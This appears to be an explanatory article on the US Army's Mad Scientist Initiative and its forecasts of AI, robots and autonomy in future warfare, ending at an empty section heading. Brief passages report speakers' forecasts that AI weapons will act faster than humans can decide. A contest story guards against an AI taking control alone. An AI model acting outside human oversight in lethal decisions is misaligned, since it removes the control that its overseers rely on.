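# The US Army's Mad Scientist Initiative and its forecasts of AI and robotics in warfare

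## What the program is and how it makes its forecasts

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a US Army program that studies how war on land may change over the coming decades. A small staff runs its conferences, blog, podcast, calls for ideas and science-fiction contests, and hands what it collects to the people who plan the Army's equipment, training and ways of fighting. From its relaunch in 2015 until October 2025, the program belonged to the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which oversaw the Army's schools and wrote its doctrine (the agreed methods units use to fight). TRADOC then merged into a new Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), which now hosts the program.

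TRADOC's intelligence staff, known as the G-2, was responsible for the work. The work covered the "operational environment", the Army's term for the conditions in which its forces will have to fight, including technology, politics and adversaries.

A first version of the program ran from 2000 to 2010, according to GovCIO Media's *Who Are the Army’s Mad Scientists?*, an undated article from about the start of 2018. It ended because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. By 2014 TRADOC was again turning its attention to the longer-term future, and the conferences resumed in 2015. At the time of the article, the team had five members, a mix of civil servants and contractors. It was led by Lee Grubbs, a retired military intelligence officer who described the group as "connective tissue" between outside experts and the military.

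Grubbs gave the period of interest as 2030 to 2050. Looking that far ahead is useful because armies change slowly. The M1 tank entered service in 1980 and is still the Army's main tank. Armies build schools, repair depots and habits of fighting around such a vehicle, and these are as hard to replace as the vehicle itself. General David Perkins, then the head of TRADOC, used armor as an example at the program's August 2016 conference. In Gary Sheftick's account, reprinted on Small Wars Journal's *Mad Scientist* page, Perkins said that a new armor-piercing charge costs little compared with a new armored vehicle, so an adversary can update faster and more cheaply than the Army can respond. A vehicle program begun today therefore relies on assumptions, stated or not, about the weapons of the 2040s.

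### Conferences, posts and calls for ideas

The program began with conferences, each with a theme and usually a university or laboratory as partner. Partners have included Georgetown (disruptive technologies, April 2015), Arizona State (megacities, April 2016), West Point (cyber forces, September 2016), and Georgia Tech (robotics and AI, March 2017). According to GovCIO Media, the staff invites about 125 people to each conference, and about 500 more watch online. The sessions are unclassified, so the team can stream them and take questions from the online audience.

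Speakers come from varied backgrounds. The August 2016 program at Georgetown included the Army's chief of staff, General Mark Milley, the novelist Max Brooks and Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist known for showing that people who already know an outcome overrate how foreseeable it was. The organizers chose presenters for the megacities event through a call for papers, but other invitations were less formal. Garth Jensen, a Navy innovation director who spoke at Georgetown, said in *Carderock’s Mad Scientist 2016 Tells Army How Culture Affects Future* (2016) that he was invited partly because he and the organizer were "innovation buddies". He also said that the name is meant to attract big thinkers, and that everyone who speaks or sits on a panel officially becomes a mad scientist. A headline about what the Army's mad scientists expect may thus rest on the opinion of a general, a professor or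 a novelist, and speaking at an event does not make any of them a representative of the Army's planners.

After a conference, the staff draws up findings, which go into the documents that set out the Army's future concepts and the capabilities they need. According to a TRADOC overview on Small Wars Journal's page, the findings also go into a yearly list of research priorities that TRADOC's commander had to recommend to the Army Staff and the Army's acquisition chief. The Association of the United States Army, a private body that supports the service, reported in May 2016 that the megacities conference had informed the training scenarios of the Army's maneuver school. U.S. Army (2018) credits the 2017 conferences with helping on the Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and on Multi-Domain Battle, a concept for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. These accounts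 come from the Army and its supporters. They usually say that a conference "informed" the Army's work, and none names a purchase or a rule that would have been different without the conference.

The best-documented example of how the team works from a question to a plan concerns Army bases. In 2017 the Army asked the team how Army installations would support a war between 2030 and 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy, gathered engineers and security experts to discuss them, and then published a "call for ideas". Small Wars Journal's page *A Soldier’s Letter Home* carries the notice, which invited papers, artwork, videos and games by March 2018. Contributors could, for example, write a soldier's letter home from a base in 2050 or imagine how a recruiter would describe that base to teenagers. A conference followed in June. Grubbs expected the year's work to produce pilot projects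 and a framework for investing in installations.

The staff calls this sort of exercise crowdsourcing. Researchers who study forecasting often use that word for averaging many separate estimates of the same quantity, so that individual errors partly cancel. The program mostly collects ideas and lets its staff choose among them, which widens the range of possibilities but doesn't cancel errors. In December 2019, for instance, it announced a nonfiction contest on the operational environment of 2035, with questions such as what surprise would look like and which past battle best represents the challenges ahead. The notice, on Small Wars Journal's page, promised the winner an invitation to speak at a 2020 event. The following month the team ran a five-minute online survey and planned to brief interim results at a virtual conference. *Army Mad Scientist Initiative advances goal to assess, analyze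 the operational environment* (Melling, 2024) described plans for a 2025 writing contest whose results would go straight into that autumn's conference.

The blog, the Mad Scientist Laboratory, began around the end of 2017 and has since passed 500 numbered posts. Staff write some of the posts and guests write many, usually with an editor's note introducing the guest. A guest post carries only its author's authority. Grubbs wanted the blog to be a place to learn and a kind of peer review, with contributions welcome "even if they are different than how we might be thinking about the future". The podcast, *The Convergence*, works on much the same principle and has run to at least 115 episodes. Its title is a favorite term of the program for the combining of separate technologies, such as AI, robotics and sensors, into a capability that none gives alone. Both outlets keep ideas in circulation,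 but neither has a fixed route to planners comparable to the yearly research list.

The initiative seeks ideas from outside the Army partly to counter the Army's insularity. "The Army only knows what it knows; and [the Army] always talks to itself," said Matt Santaspirt, an intelligence representative of Army Futures Command, in an interview with Suits (2019), in *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'*. The blog also addresses this problem by publishing dissent. In early 2018 Grubbs was considering a contrarian contributor who would attack the prevailing view, and later that year "Tenth Man" posts began to appear. The name refers to a rule, made popular by Brooks's novel *World War Z*, that if nine analysts agree, the tenth has a duty to argue the opposite. One post in the series disputed common views on AI and the nature of war, and a set from 2019 challenged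 the staff's own assumptions about the operational environment and the future force.

The program also uses the terms "black swan" and "pink flamingo". A black swan, in the statistician Nassim Taleb's usage, is an event that looks improbable on present knowledge and has an outsized effect. Hoffman (2015) added the second term in *Black Swans and Pink Flamingos*. A pink flamingo, in the definition that the writer Adam Elkus quotes, is "a predictable event that is ignored due to cognitive biases" of leaders trapped by institutional forces. The blog discussed both terms in a post, and later authors applied them to the Arctic and to Army bases. Pink flamingos are more practical to look for, because a staff can list known problems that no one has budgeted for but can't list events that nobody can foresee. However, the same office picks the contrarians and publishes them, so it may never publish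 a dissent that it finds absurd.

### The science-fiction contests

In November 2016 the program opened its first science-fiction contest, on warfare in 2030 to 2050. According to the rules in TRADOC's *Warfare 2030-2050*, any adult, with or without a military connection, could enter a story of up to 5,000 words, and the Army could freely use any entry. The winner would present the story at a conference and have it made into a short video. The organizers asked for ideas that were "unorthodox and outside of what the Army is already considering" in TRADOC's flyer, *Mad Scientist Science Fiction Writing Contest*.

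More than 150 stories arrived from ten countries, Russia and Ukraine among them. The staff published a compendium of the better ones, and Shabro and Winer (2017), in *U.S. Army TRADOC Mad Scientist Sci-Fi Stories*, boiled the whole pile down to a list of recurring technologies:

- Drones, the most common of all, from microscopic to the size of ordinary aircraft and ships. They were often autonomous and fought in swarms on land, at sea, in the air and even in space.
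- Heads-up displays, usually with augmented reality, which lays computer images over what the soldier sees.
- Human enhancement, from stimulant pills to permanent implants and genetic changes.
- Advanced AI that learned by itself, had its users' trust and helped to control weapons and make decisions. In some stories it was sentient.
- New materials, which made exoskeletons and spacecraft possible.

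They also identified several themes. Convergence appeared again, with technologies driving one another forward. Sensors everywhere intensified the contest between hiding and finding. Because events moved so fast, armies in many stories relied on smaller units with greater firepower and more freedom to decide.

The list leaves out details of individual stories. In *The Defense of Gipper's Twist* (Toronto, 2017), a young officer lands in Panama with an Army-issued heads-up display that fails in the humidity within half a minute. The officer switches to a commercial pair, a graduation present, and leads a strike team in which only some members are human. A tally would count this story towards heads-up displays, although its point about them is that the Army's version does not work.

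Shabro and Winer gave no figures for how often each technology came up. David (2017), in *Science Fiction vs. Science Funding*, supplied a more formal analysis, which the Army Research Laboratory sponsored. David, a computer scientist at a contracting firm, took 104 of the 156 entries and compared them with about 25,000 notices in which the Defense Department had invited small businesses to propose research. An algorithm sorted each collection into 100 "topics", a topic being a set of words that tend to occur together, each with a weight. David then measured how alike every story topic was to every research topic, 10,000 pairs in all, by cosine similarity:

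similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of word i in the two topics. The result is 0 if the topics share no words and 1 if they match exactly.

Drones appeared in both the stories and the research notices. Research on heat, vibration and materials had little counterpart in the stories. One topic, with "troops" and "holographic" among its leading words, appeared only in the fiction. In the notices, "virtual" and "reality" appeared rarely and in connection with training, and "augmented" was not among the 50 most heavily weighted words of any topic. David concluded that the Pentagon's notices gave little attention to using such displays in combat. That may be right, but the notices went back to 1983, so three decades of older text could easily have hidden a recent burst of interest.

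Counts like these are decent evidence of what people who enter an Army writing contest find vivid. They also show what the Army's research notices leave out, and David found the stories stronger than the notices on how technologies might interact and affect people. But the counts are poor evidence of what will happen. The writers had seen many of the same films, so a hundred stories with drones in them are far from a hundred independent judgments. The dates came from the contest's title, so a swarm in a story set in 2040 is no evidence of when swarms will arrive. Shabro and Winer defended the exercise by pointing out that *Star Trek* and *Back to the Future* had anticipated mobile devices and video calls, but a fair test would also count what those films and series got wrong. The organizers asked for unorthodox ideas but summarized the entries by what most of them had in common, so the odd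 ideas survive only in the stories.

The 2019 contest asked about a fight in 2030 with a near-peer, an adversary almost as strong as the United States, and drew 77 entries. According to Small Wars Journal's *Takeaways from the Mad Scientist Science Fiction Writing Contest 2019* (2019), the science-fiction author David Brin was the senior judge, and the staff again distilled the entries into common themes. Colonel Jasper Jeffers won with a story about fewer than 200 soldiers whose brain implants link them to a powerful military AI, the MIND. Four-legged robots the size of camels carry their missiles, and quadcopters circle their convoy. These gadgets are familiar from the 2017 list, but the story's safeguard and the cause of its war are less so. Three of the soldiers must act together to open the AI's resources, so that neither a rogue soldier nor the machine can take over alone. The war starts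 because a weakened state runs its options through freely available AI and becomes confident that it should attack.

Chadwick (2019) wrote about the same invented countries, Donovia and Otso, in *Mad Science Fiction*, a semi-finalist. Drones fill the air so thickly that any jet attacking them is badly damaged. Donovia sends out millions of microdrones each day to search for radio signals, so every transmission is a risk. Soldiers shelter in buried workshops, where they print spare parts. Just over a year into the war, the United States runs out of rechargeable batteries for its small drones and sensors. This shortage is perhaps the most useful detail in the story for a logistics planner, but a list of recurring technologies would leave it out and record the story only under "drones".

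### Describing the future without predicting it

Perkins told the August 2016 conference that there was "a preoccupation with trying to predict the future" and asked the participants to describe it instead. Perkins used "describe" to mean understanding the variables and how they are changing without "hardwiring" a solution. In the armor example, a planner who predicts that one particular missile will dominate in 2050 may build a vehicle to defeat it and be stuck with that vehicle. If the planner instead notices that the cost of attack is falling faster than the cost of protection, they will look for other ways to keep a crew alive, without needing to know which missile will dominate.

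Santaspirt told Suits in 2019 that the team cannot predict the future, so it offers a range of possibilities and aims "to be less wrong than our adversary". This modest standard is sensible for an army, which has to beat an opponent, but nobody can check whether the team meets it without knowing what the adversary expected.

In practice, the program still often presents its findings as predictions. AUSA reported, as one insight from the October 2015 conference, that the Army "will recruit" its soldiers from 2025 onward "as world-class athletes", with the help of advanced computing. The statement doesn't indicate how confident anyone was. Few of the program's outputs include probabilities, and there are none in the official conference summaries or in Shabro and Winer's account of the stories. Exceptions are most likely to be in the work of its fellows at the Army War College, five of whom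 wrote *Estimation of Technological Convergence by 2035*, a report that the Army Mad Scientist Initiative posted.

The program made this omission even though the 2016 conference had a panel on forecasting. A post by guest blogger Nir Buras, which Small Wars Journal carried in February 2019, illustrates the alternative. Buras used forecasts that the futurists William Halal and Michael Marien had published in 2011. They had questioned more than sixty experts using a version of the Delphi method, in which each expert gives an estimate, sees what the others think and revises it. Buras turned the resulting numbers into three scenarios for the urban future, called the High-Tech City, the Feral City and Muddling Through, so that readers could consider how the Army would operate in each.

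## The forecasts of 2015 to 2019

The program's first forecasts contained little about AI. A conference at Georgetown in April 2015 was about how the United States could keep its technological lead, and a second in October was about the soldier of 2025. TRADOC G-2's own summary, *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences*, covers computing power, quantum computers and "machine to machine learning", but does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

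The staff had higher hopes for improving people. Tailored diets, smart drugs and specialized games might bring the soldier of 2025 to full physical and mental potential, while a network of sensors, processors and robots let that soldier see more of the battlefield. The Army could "potentially" recruit such people like world-class athletes. AUSA changed "potentially" to "will", so some of the program's apparent overconfidence may have come from others retelling its findings.

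The April forecast that lasted was about the American lead, which the staff called "fleeting and costly". They expected near-peers to close the gap quickly because states and companies everywhere were paying for research and the results were spreading. Two years later, this forecast became the central idea of the G-2's main assessment.

### Robots on patrol and the future of the infantry

The Mad Scientist Initiative held a two-day conference on robots and AI in March 2017, and the Army issued its strategy on robotic and autonomous systems during the same two days. Kimmons (2017), in *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots*, reported two forecasts from the strategy that are easy to mistake for the program's. By 2025, soldiers would patrol cities on foot beside robots carrying their packs, with uncrewed aircraft overhead to warn of nearby enemies. By 2040,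 autonomous systems would be fully integrated into the force.

The strategy came out the day after the first speeches, so the conference can't have supplied those dates, although the Army later credited the 2017 conferences with helping with the strategy. The dates are also partly statements of intent. The Army could make the 2025 forecast come true by buying enough load-carrying vehicles, but it doesn't have that control over a forecast about an enemy. It is unclear what would count as "fully integrated" in 2040.

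The Army's own engineers were more cautious on stage. Augustus Fountain, a deputy chief scientist, said that the algorithms lacked funding and that even the slickest machine would not work without them. Robert Sadowski, a chief roboticist at the Army's tank research center, said that the driverless convoys then in testing would still need soldiers to keep them out of enemy hands. He added that people would still make any decision to kill and that no "Terminator robots" would roam the battlefield.

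The speakers at Georgetown that July went much further. Air Force Times reported several partly conflicting predictions about the infantry. Many of the experts imagined the infantry leader as a coordinator who reads data from a heads-up display, directs several weapons and drones, and mainly decides whether to fire. Others thought people would leave most of the shooting to machines and work with civilians or in special operations. Radhika Roy, an Army electronics engineer, regarded even these changes as half measures. Roy expected AI systems to fight each other, learn as they went, and become so fast that people no longer took part in decisions.

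Mathison Hall, a Marine infantry officer and analyst who had won the conference's paper contest against more than 150 entries, told the audience of a possible "Human Horizon" beyond which machines do the fighting. It could be 30 to 40 years away or sooner, according to Army Times. That puts it between 2047 and 2057, but "or sooner" makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

These were only speakers' opinions, but they conflict with Sadowski's. His assurance about lethal decisions covered only American weapons. Jeffrey Becker, a defense consultant, told the July conference that adversaries would field automated systems and "do what we wouldn't do". If Becker was right, and if automation makes a force much faster, a force that keeps a person in charge of every shot could lose battles. Neither speaker had evidence from a war between such forces.

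### Two eras, with 2035 as the dividing line

TRADOC released the G-2's long-range forecast, *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Future Warfare* (2017), at the July conference. The G-2 divided the years to 2050 into two periods. In the Era of Accelerated Human Progress, from 2017 to 2035, rivals use new technology and methods to catch up with the United States and, in some areas, overtake it. In the Era of Contested Equality, from 2035 to 2050, technology changes war more deeply, but nobody keeps a lead for long.

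Rivals can draw equal with the leader by stealing designs, buying commercial technology and investing in a few chosen areas, without paying for all the research that the leader had to fund. A breakthrough still helps whoever makes it, but only until the others adapt. The G-2 expected that by mid-century, engagements would routinely involve lasers, hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks and AI, and would move too fast for humans to react. A defender facing swarms of cheap drones could run out of expensive interceptors before the attacker ran out of drones.

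The 2017 paper was a staff document, with a notice that its views were not necessarily Army policy. It drew heavily on a draft by David Fastabend and Jeffrey Becker, so Becker's remarks at the conference are not independent support for it. In October 2019 TRADOC reissued most of the text as Pamphlet 525-92. This gave the text official standing, because the pamphlet applies to every Army activity that develops such things as doctrine, training and equipment.

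TRADOC credited Mad Scientist with "critical inputs", a few of which appear in the pamphlet's footnotes. For example, the pamphlet warns that AI will shatter many industries and livelihoods, citing remarks that the writer Peter Singer made at the August 2016 conference. Although this was a speaker's opinion, the official publication presents it much like the statements around it.

In the foreword, Lieutenant General Theodore Martin repeated Perkins's distinction between describing and predicting, but the first substantive section is headed "Forecasting the future", and most of what follows is in the future tense. Both editions also contain lists of "potential game changers". In the list to 2035, the entry on robots has more than 40 countries developing military robots "with some level of autonomy". A country with a single experimental machine would count, so the entry doesn't show how many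 robots would fight or what they would do.

AI has no entry of its own on any of the lists, and the term is absent from both 2019 lists. This is odd, because elsewhere in the pamphlet TRADOC suggested that AI may be the most disruptive technology of our time. Perhaps the staff thought of it as part of other technologies. The 2050 list consists of lasers and radio-frequency weapons, rail guns, better propellants and explosives, synthetic biology, networked devices and new power sources. Robots appear on that list only as targets, since lasers can counter drones and swarms.

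Between 2017 and 2019 the staff changed several of the forecasts that concern AI and robots, as well as the date for China:

| Subject | 2017 paper | 2019 pamphlet |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms | On the game-changer list for 2050 | On the list for 2035, and working across land, sea and air |
| Uncrewed systems by mid-century | "Could" be significant elements of a force | "Will" be a significant percentage of a force |
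| AI in command | AI-assisted decisions become normal for a defender | AI gathers and analyzes information so that commanders can decide |
| China overtakes Russia as the main threat | Before 2035 | Around 2030 |

The change on swarms is smaller than it looks, because the 2017 text already had small, cheap swarms entering service before 2035. Moving them mostly brought the list into line with the text. The change from "could" to "will" is harder to justify, because the staff gave no new evidence for it. They became more careful about command, and added a warning that gaps in the data limit what narrow AI (AI built for one kind of task) can do in some places.

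The pamphlet isn't always consistent either. In a single paragraph, TRADOC suggested that sensors might end strategic deception and then expected armies to practice "elaborate strategic, multi-domain deception operations".

Readers had objected to the 2017 version on broader grounds. One, replying to TRADOC G-2's *Feedback Request*, thought it overestimated rivals' budgets and technology, and pointed out that Russia and China had trouble copying aircraft engines. Another, commenting on Small Wars Journal's page for the paper, doubted that the character of war had changed much since the Cold War. But *Assessing the Operational Environment* (2018), the G-2's follow-up in Small Wars Journal, found American superiority eroding in several areas, and the 2019 pamphlet kept the forecast of rough equality.

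### Why fights would be short and wars long

*An Advanced Engagement Battlespace*, a G-2 assessment published in Small Wars Journal in October 2017 under the Mad Scientist byline, gives the fullest reasoning behind these forecasts. It covers the period to 2050, but the staff thought the changes might already have begun. They started from the "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors, weapons and command links are joined so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. Soviet theorists imagined such a system in the 1970s, and the United States built it first. The G-2 assumed that the American monopoly had ended.

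The argument starts with cheap sensors. Most armies would have access to satellite surveillance, advanced radars and many kinds of drone, and civilians with smartphones would add to what an army could see. The G-2 held that such sensors cost far less than the means of defeating them, so finding forces would become easier relative to hiding them. To stay hidden, a unit must generally stop moving, stop transmitting and give off less heat.

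Precise weapons spread at the same time, even to non-state groups. An enemy can then hit most of what it finds, and where it can't find anything, it can bombard a whole area with cluster munitions or fuel-air explosives. Massing troops becomes very dangerous, so forces spread out. Interceptors, lasers and jammers can shield a few important places, but in the wide stretches between them soldiers have to lie still or keep moving.

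If both sides have this equipment, the side that moves reveals its position, while a defender can wait under cover with passive sensors. The advantage on land therefore shifts to the defense, and much of the battlefield becomes a "no man's land" for movement. Some had suggested that constant movement would outrun the enemy's targeting, but the G-2 replied that nobody had tested this against future targeting speeds.

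When armies had to attack, the G-2 expected them to do so in short pulses. They would prepare with cyberattacks and information operations, strike violently for a brief period, seize an objective and return at once to the defensive, so that the enemy would bear the losses of retaking it. Supplies would also move in pulses, with each delivery resetting what the staff called a unit's "expiration clock", which runs down until the next delivery. Cities would become the normal place to fight because they offer underground cover, electronic clutter and workshops that can make parts.

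Such fights would end quickly but settle little. Against an equal, the effects of a successful strike soon fade, and the attacker can't easily exploit them. The G-2 therefore concluded that engagements will be fast while campaigns may drag on. The staff expected almost the reverse for nuclear deterrence. Sensors that can find mobile missile launchers increase the reward for shooting first, whereas soldiers on the ground do better by waiting.

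The reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on the claim about the price of sensors, for which the G-2 cited a single think-tank report. Three months earlier, General Perkins had described a cheap way to counter sensors. Army Times reported that he imagined hundreds or thousands of false signals that look just like a headquarters' real transmitter, so that the enemy wastes time working out which one matters. If decoys stay cheap, forces trying to hide recover some of what they lost and movement becomes less deadly. The staff also wrote of a "compelling consensus" about the coming changes, but most of their endnotes cite other Army papers and briefings, so the consensus was largely within the Army.

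### Jamming, milliseconds and the human in the loop

Both sides in such a war would attack each other's communications, and the G-2 told commanders to expect periods when they could not reach their units. Some units would disconnect on purpose, to stay hidden or to keep the enemy out of their networks. Commanders would have to leave decisions to junior leaders. The staff called one version of this "Conditions Command", in which a unit acts when it recognizes certain conditions, without waiting for a superior to confirm the order.

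Other forecasters assumed that the network would work. In *Visualizing Multi-Domain Battle 2030-2050*, Ayalin and Brady (2017), two outside authors who worked as a management consultant and a data analyst, imagined a "smart brain", an AI that would filter intelligence for each soldier and suggest what to do. They knew that networks were vulnerable and that soldiers could be overwhelmed by information, but the soldier they imagined still depends on a steady flow of data, which the G-2 expected an enemy to cut.

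The G-2 wrote that the time between a decision and an attack might in many cases shrink to milliseconds, with automated sensors and a human "on the loop". A person in the loop approves each attack, a person on the loop supervises and can stop the machine, and a person out of the loop has no part in it. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal. A supervisor therefore can't judge each shot in a process that takes milliseconds, but can set the rules beforehand and switch the machine off afterwards.

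John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, had named this kind of fighting "hyperwar" in July 2017. Participants in Army wargames preferred "hyperactive battlefield", and a joint Army and Marine Corps briefing used "compressed battlefield". The G-2 declined to choose a name or to settle the underlying dispute, which it presented as one between two camps. Allen and Husain expected AI to make up for human failings in speed, attention and diligence, and on that view the better algorithms might decide a war. The other camp held that only human judgment can create military art, though training, enhancement and machine tools could improve it. The 2017 draft that the G-2 had commissioned took this second view.

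The G-2's most useful contribution here was to separate attack from defense. An attacker has to coordinate many forces against a prepared enemy, which takes planning and leaves time for people to make decisions. A defender facing hypersonic missiles or lasers has almost no time to react, so its decisions become "increasingly automated and even autonomous". This reasoning implies that machines will take over defensive fire well before they run an offensive.

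*An Advanced Engagement Battlespace* bases its case for autonomy on speed. The staff's own forecast of jamming gives another reason, because a weapon that loses its link to an operator must either give up or carry on alone. The staff drew that conclusion about junior commanders but did not extend it to machines. In 2019 TRADOC also asked, without answering, whether an army may lawfully use autonomous robots against human soldiers, and whether it is ethical to send a soldier into danger when a robot could go.

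### The Army Research Laboratory's war of 2050

A separate Army forecast reached similar conclusions. In March 2015 the Army Research Office sponsored a workshop at which more than 30 scientists, soldiers and futurists tried to picture a battle in 2050. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) reported the results, with a notice that it is not an official Army position. Its lead author was Alexander Kott of the Army Research Laboratory. The Mad Scientist program shared the results on its page *The Battlefield in the Year 2050*, and its blog later republished a forecast by Kott of ground warfare in that year. In 2018 the program also asked its readers for ideas about AI in battle, but their answers carry less authority than the workshop report or Kott's forecast.

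*War of 2050* (Kott, Alberts and Wang, 2015) summarized what the workshop expected. Robots would be everywhere, from insect-sized sensors to troop carriers, and some munitions would hunt in "wolf packs". Software agents would defend networks, check facts and advise commanders. Fewer humans would fight, those who did would have physical and mental enhancements, and mixed teams of people and robots would be the main units. Like the G-2, the participants thought that forces would find it hard to hide, but they put more weight on deception than the G-2 did. They expected each side to feed the other convincing false information, and thought the ability to tell what was true would decide the war. Every robot and enhanced soldier would depend on computers that an enemy could attack.

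In this forecast, weapons would stay under human control only on the assumption that the combatants obeyed a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Kott and colleagues said they could not know what other countries would do. That is more candid than Sadowski's assurance, but it does not resolve Becker's worry about less scrupulous opponents.

Kott's later work describes a bold future but makes modest claims about the machines. Kott told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that humans would be "one of the species of intelligence" on the battlefield. Yet in a 2018 paper quoted by The Next Web (2018), Kott expected most intelligent devices to resemble existing sensors, guided missiles and drones. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, added that the AI of the time did not yet handle the special difficulties of a network of such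 devices well. More remarks of this kind would have made the G-2's forecasts easier to use, since a planner needs to know how much of the predicted technology already works.

### The case against hyperwar

Some contributors thought the discussion gave too much attention to gadgets. A 2016 essay on Small Wars Journal accepted that the wars of 2050 would involve advanced robots, but expected those wars to remain human, political and mostly urban. It also expected adversaries to find cheap ways to defeat costly technology.

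Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer, of the University of Denver's Pardee Center, raised the objection in a 2019 guest post on the program's own blog. According to the center's summary, *On Hype and Hyperwar*, they asked readers to give up futurism inspired by science fiction and study measurable trends, such as the slow shifts in population and economic strength among the great powers and the developing world.

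Their advice has a practical basis, since everyone who will be 18 in 2035 had been born by the end of 2017. A forecaster can therefore estimate the number of possible recruits far better than the number of swarms. Meisel and Moyer's point bears more on the G-2's conclusion that wars between equals will be long, because a long war depends heavily on each side's population and industry. It does not refute the G-2's reasoning about sensors, and a platoon leader can't use population figures to predict what a drone will do. TRADOC did include aging populations and youth bulges in the 2019 pamphlet, but mainly as causes of instability.

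## How the forecasts were revised, 2020 to 2026

After 2019 the Army divided its forecasting between two commands. The 2019 pamphlet had covered the years to 2050, and TRADOC credited its forecast jointly to the G-2 and to Army Futures Command, which the Army had created in 2018 to direct modernization. Futures Command then wrote its own pamphlet, *Future Operational Environment: Forging the Future in an Uncertain World 2035-2050*, while TRADOC concentrated on the years to 2030.

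The new pamphlet also used a different method. TRADOC had described one course of events across two eras, whereas Futures Command described four alternative futures that the Army could encounter. A planner who doubts one step in a single forecast has no alternative to plan from, but a planner with four can look for vehicles or units that would be useful in all of them. However, a wide range of futures is hard to prove wrong unless the forecaster assigns a probability to each.

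In early 2023 Futures Command's intelligence directorate wrote the first version of a "running estimate" for 2040. According to Soldier Systems, an online military equipment outlet, the estimate drew on earlier forecasts, including the command's own pamphlet, and the directorate planned to update it continually. Officials discussed the work at an Army symposium that March, and the U.S. Army's *Army intelligence, operations analysis provides insight into future operational environment* said it was meant to inform how the Army would operate in 2040. Continual updating makes sense when a war is changing the evidence every month, but it makes the forecasters harder to hold to account, because nobody can check what they expected in 2023 unless the directorate keeps the old versions.

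### Drones over Nagorno-Karabakh

The first war relevant to the 2019 pamphlet was in autumn 2020, when Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in six weeks. It used Turkish and other drones to find and destroy tanks and artillery. The Mad Scientist blog published lessons from the war in at least two parts. The second, which Small Wars Journal's *TRADOC Mad Scientist Library* (2021) announced in March, called the war "a combat proving ground" in which the two sides' sponsors could test new weapons and concepts.

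That claim is about who learns from a war and doesn't imply that drones decide wars. It fits the staff's 2015 forecast that any American lead would be fleeting, because a state can learn what works from other countries' wars.

Elsewhere in the Army, Colonel Scott Shaw, the outgoing head of the Asymmetric Warfare Group, went further and concluded that "a less funded nation can do combined arms warfare". Combined arms warfare is the coordinated use of forces such as armor, artillery and aircraft. *U.S. Army using Karabakh conflict to study drone warfare* (2021) reported that Shaw pointed to videos of drones hitting tanks, guns and troops. The videos are good evidence that cheap drones can hit these targets, but armies seldom publish their misses, so the videos don't reliably indicate how often drones succeed.

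Azerbaijan had better drones than Armenian forces in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, and it attacked and won. This seems to count against the G-2's 2017 argument that cheap sensors and precise weapons favor the defense, although the G-2 had assumed that both sides would have such equipment, and Armenian forces had little to match Azerbaijan's. Duvar English's *Turkish drones' role in Azerbaijan's victory in Nagorno-Karabakh* reported that experts still could not tell whether drones favored attackers or defenders.

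In the same article, Michael Kofman, an analyst at the research organization CNA, criticized the Army more sharply. The Army's operating concept relied on "convergence", meaning the use of weapons from several domains at once. Kofman thought the Army had persuaded itself of the shock this would produce, without support from history. Some analysts expected a long war of attrition instead. The G-2, the Army's intelligence staff, had reached much the same conclusion in 2017, when it expected fast engagements and slow campaigns, so the objection applied more to the Army's plans for winning than to the G-2's forecast.

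The program also published a post in this period titled *How Big of a Deal are Drone Swarms?* TRADOC had listed swarms as a potential game changer without estimating how much they would change. The question could not be settled from the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, because most of the drones there flew singly, with people steering them or choosing their targets.

### The 2021 assessment

TRADOC's next revision owed more to a virus than to a war. In the foreword to TRADOC's *The Operational Environment (2021-2030)*, its commander, General Paul Funk, admitted that the COVID-19 pandemic was reshaping the operational environment "in ways we did not foresee two years ago". The 2019 pamphlet had mentioned pandemics as a possible threat, but without working out the consequences. The staff now did so through four "worlds" of their own, which are easy to confuse with Futures Command's four futures.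 TRADOC's worlds run only to 2028:

- **Status Quo Reprieve.** The pandemic changes little, and China and Russia reach "contested equality" with the United States around 2030.
- **Relative Advantage.** All three countries suffer about equally, but China and Russia put more of their effort into defense and pose a significant challenge by 2025 to 2028. The staff thought this the most likely outcome.
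- **Mind the Gap.** China and Russia recover quickly and the United States does not, so the challenge comes within a few years. The staff considered this the most dangerous world.
- **New Renaissance.** The United States recovers faster and outpaces its rivals. This was the best case and the least likely.

Ranking the four worlds by likelihood is an improvement on the unqualified "will" of 2019, but "most likely" could mean a 30 percent chance or an 80 percent chance. The worlds differ mainly in how quickly each country recovers. A planner can use them to get a range of dates by which rivals might catch up, but they are little help in deciding how many drones to buy.

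The 2019 forecast had the Era of Contested Equality beginning in 2035. The revised forecast had equality arriving around 2030, even in the scenario in which the pandemic changed little. TRADOC attributed the change to the pandemic, two years of analysis of China and Russia, and those countries' military modernization. It still described the basic tenets of the older pamphlet as valid.

A second version of the text, probably the earlier one, ranks the adversaries differently. The first version calls China alone the "pacing threat", the rival against which the Army measures itself, and describes Russia as a near-peer. In the second, TRADOC gave both countries that label but judged that China had overtaken Russia or soon would, which the 2019 pamphlet had forecast for around 2030. The staff also expected the three powers to have roughly equal technology by 2028. They wrote that Russia generally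 preferred to act quickly and then negotiate a settlement before American forces could arrive. This was a reasonable guide to how Russia would begin its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but not to how long the war would last.

Drones had a small part in this and do not appear in the key judgments. The staff identified four other areas in which adversaries had built an advantage: cyberattacks, long-range precision weapons, ground-based air defenses and electronic warfare. Uncrewed aircraft are mentioned there as carriers of Chinese jamming equipment. AI is mentioned as part of a Chinese concept, "intelligentized warfare", which puts AI at the center of how a force fights.

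The staff concluded mainly that when technology is roughly equal, the side with the better soldiers and the better way of fighting has the advantage, and that a lead in equipment may not last. They also suggested that the Army could offset its rivals' numbers with "cost-informed systems more easily produced at scale". Cheap drones fit that description, but the staff presented it as a general principle for equipping the force.

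### Ukraine, and a conference about history

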